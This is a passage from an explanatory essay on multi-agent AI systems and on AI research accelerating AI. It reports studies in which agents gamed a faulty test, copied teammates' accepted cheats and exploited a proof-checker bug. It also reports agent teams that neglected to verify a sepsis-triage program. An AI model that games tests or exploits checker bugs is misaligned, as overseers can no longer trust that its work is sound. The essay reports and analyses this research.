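The figures of 1.2 and 1.8 exaggerate the problem somewhat, because 30 copies that all give the right answer also count as one. But Bertalanič and Fortuna found the same levelling off when they looked at which questions each copy got right. Teams that mixed different models did better. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Both groups of researchers used mainly small models, so the exact numbers may not apply to the best models. The benefit of mixing is also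 limited, because there are few leading models and their makers train them on much of the same text.

Shared mistakes matter most when agents vote. If a program can check the answer, one success in a million attempts is enough, even if the others all fail in the same way. Large numbers of agents should therefore help most with tasks like proofs and code, where single AI systems are already strongest, and least with judging work that no program can check. For example, if three copies of an agent review a paper and all notice the same errors, they do no better than one.

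### Problems that belong to nobody

A team can also neglect a problem that any of its members would have dealt with alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) had a single agent and a team of one manager and eight programmers each write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

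No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models.

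Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for bystanders failing to help because others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed cases, and to fix it if they did. Once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours, the single agent's average lead fell from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence but not proof, because another AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts after being told how well each program had done, and something else about the teams could have affected both their behaviour and their results.

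The results were less clear for a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility clearly explained part of the gap for only one of them. The size of the gap therefore doesn't seem to depend in any simple way on how capable the model is. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 12 tasks, also found that teams could behave less ethically than a single copy of the same model.

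The most effective remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down what a safe program must do. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. Human companies have safety officers for the same reason, and an AI organisation can appoint one by adding a few sentences to its instructions.

### How cheating spreads

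A shared memory can spread bad methods as well as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7 per cent of agents working alone did so. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of agents cheated in this way after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

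In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated as well. One likely reason is that agents could learn, even from a rejected cheat, how to pass a test that honest code could not.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. It was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12 per cent.

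However, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem in these networks cheated on it, so the habit did not last there. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. An organisation made up of copies of one model takes on that model's tendencies, good or bad.

Agents sometimes resist when others in their group cheat. In the mathematics experiment in which an agent found a bug in a proof checker, other agents quickly learned of the bug and began to use it. Genewein and colleagues report that some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The objectors had no power to punish the cheats or stop the experiment, whereas human institutions give auditors and courts powers of this kind.

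### A search with 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Together the copies worked almost 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in eleven years. A search like this suits a team because each agent can examine different sequences without waiting for the others.

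The discovery may not have been new. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

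If people chose where to look, the search is good evidence that agents can do a lot of work quickly but weak evidence that they can decide what is worth doing. We also can't tell how much the number of agents mattered without comparing the result with a smaller team's on the same search. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does.

### When AI does the research on AI

So far we have assumed that the agents' ability is fixed. But agents that work on AI research can help build better agents, which then do more research. Whether this feedback speeds up or dies out depends on two numbers.

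Let *A* be AI ability, measured by how much research work AI systems can do, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common model in economics is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *k* is a constant. The number λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and have the same ideas. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same effort brings 24 per cent less growth each time ability doubles.

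If AI systems do the research, effort grows in proportion to ability, so *A* can replace *E*:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

Each doubling of ability then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, this factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. With β at 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

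| λ | β | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |

In every row, ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as able, but this takes six years or twenty depending on a fairly small difference in β. In the top row, the formula predicts infinite ability after less than eight years, so something it leaves out must eventually slow progress.

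### What the estimates say about λ and β

Progress accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Even so, the feedback would have accelerated progress if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort. Over about 43 years, the number of transistors doubled roughly 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. For the growth rate to stay constant, λ times four must have equalled β times 21, so λ was about five times β. But a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research, so this ratio may not carry over to AI.

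Estimates for software are closer to the threshold. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean progress slows down. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle. That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion, because it includes both rapid acceleration and a steady slowdown.

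AI researchers might also have a different λ from human ones. If copies of one model keep having the same ideas, doubling their number would add less than doubling the number of human researchers. But agents that could read all of one another's work would have less reason to repeat it.

Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be a minor obstacle, because AI agents that do research are easy to multiply. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, an AI company could run 18 times as many of these agents within about 15 months. Without any rise in spending, this would take about two years, whereas the chip industry took four decades to increase its number of researchers that much.

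### Computing power and experiments

The formula assumes that research needs only researchers. AI research also needs computers for experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Suppose that thinking and computing power matter equally, so that

*E* = √(thinking × computing power)

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies effort by only 1.41, which is equivalent to cutting λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.4, each doubling of ability would then take 7 per cent more time than the last, instead of 13 per cent less. A shortage of computers could therefore make progress slow down instead of speeding up, even if AI researchers were excellent and cost nothing.

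How badly a shortage of computing power would hurt depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from the records of four leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. More research work could make up for the shortage in one model, but not in the other, which allowed for the need to run experiments on AI models as large as the leading ones.

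Better researchers would probably waste fewer experiments. They might also make AI programs more efficient, so that the same computers could run more experiments. But even the best researchers would have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

### Saturation

Even if AI ability kept growing, its effect on the economy might level off. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into work that someone could do from anywhere with a computer and work that needs a physical presence. A school, for example, needs teachers and classrooms as well as good teaching materials, so better materials help only up to a point.

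They describe this with a formula that economists often use for combining two inputs. A simple version is

*Y* = (½*P*^ρ + ½*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is total output, *P* is physical work and *I* is intelligence. The number ρ says how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, each is of little use without the other. The table keeps *P* at 1 and uses invented values of ρ.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output if each needs the other (ρ = −1) | Output if one can replace the other (ρ = 0.5) |
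|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

In the middle column, output can never more than double, no matter how much intelligence there is. Kording and Marinescu think the real economy is more like this column. They suggest that economists who expect modest effects from AI and technologists who expect explosive growth mostly disagree about this one number.

Their case for a negative ρ is weaker. They take their main value from research on how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, which is a different question. They also cite the Swedish data in which ability levels off among top earners, but data from Finland and Norway show no such plateau. Physical work also need not stay fixed, because AI systems that designed better robots and factories would raise *P* too, although building them would take time.

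Even if they are right, AI ability could keep rising for a while after the rest of the economy stops gaining much from it, because research on AI software needs little physical work once the computers are in place.

### Improving only what can be scored

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects the feedback to be much narrower than the formula implies. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre could practise only tasks they could score. They would become superb programmers without learning to run a company or design a useful military drone.

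The internet is full of code, which is a record of programmers' work. For most other jobs, it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning a job from these to learning chess from the commentary instead of the games. Simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would have to know what success looks like to build them. Some of the facts don't exist in advance, since nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until a company sells it.

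Even programming scores can be misleading. Reed notes that on one popular test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

One reply is that people learn new jobs without thousands of practice runs, so automated researchers might invent an AI system that learns as quickly. Reed doubts that the researchers could recognise such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too pessimistic, because they could test it on games, sciences and programming languages that were new to it. But the system might still learn these subjects much better than it would learn to negotiate.

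Reed concludes that superintelligence outside fields like coding will not arrive until companies use AI throughout the economy. That need not take long. If 10,000 copies of a system each spent a week in a different office and pooled what they learned, they would gain 192 years of experience in that week. But they would still need years to find out whether a long-term strategy had worked.
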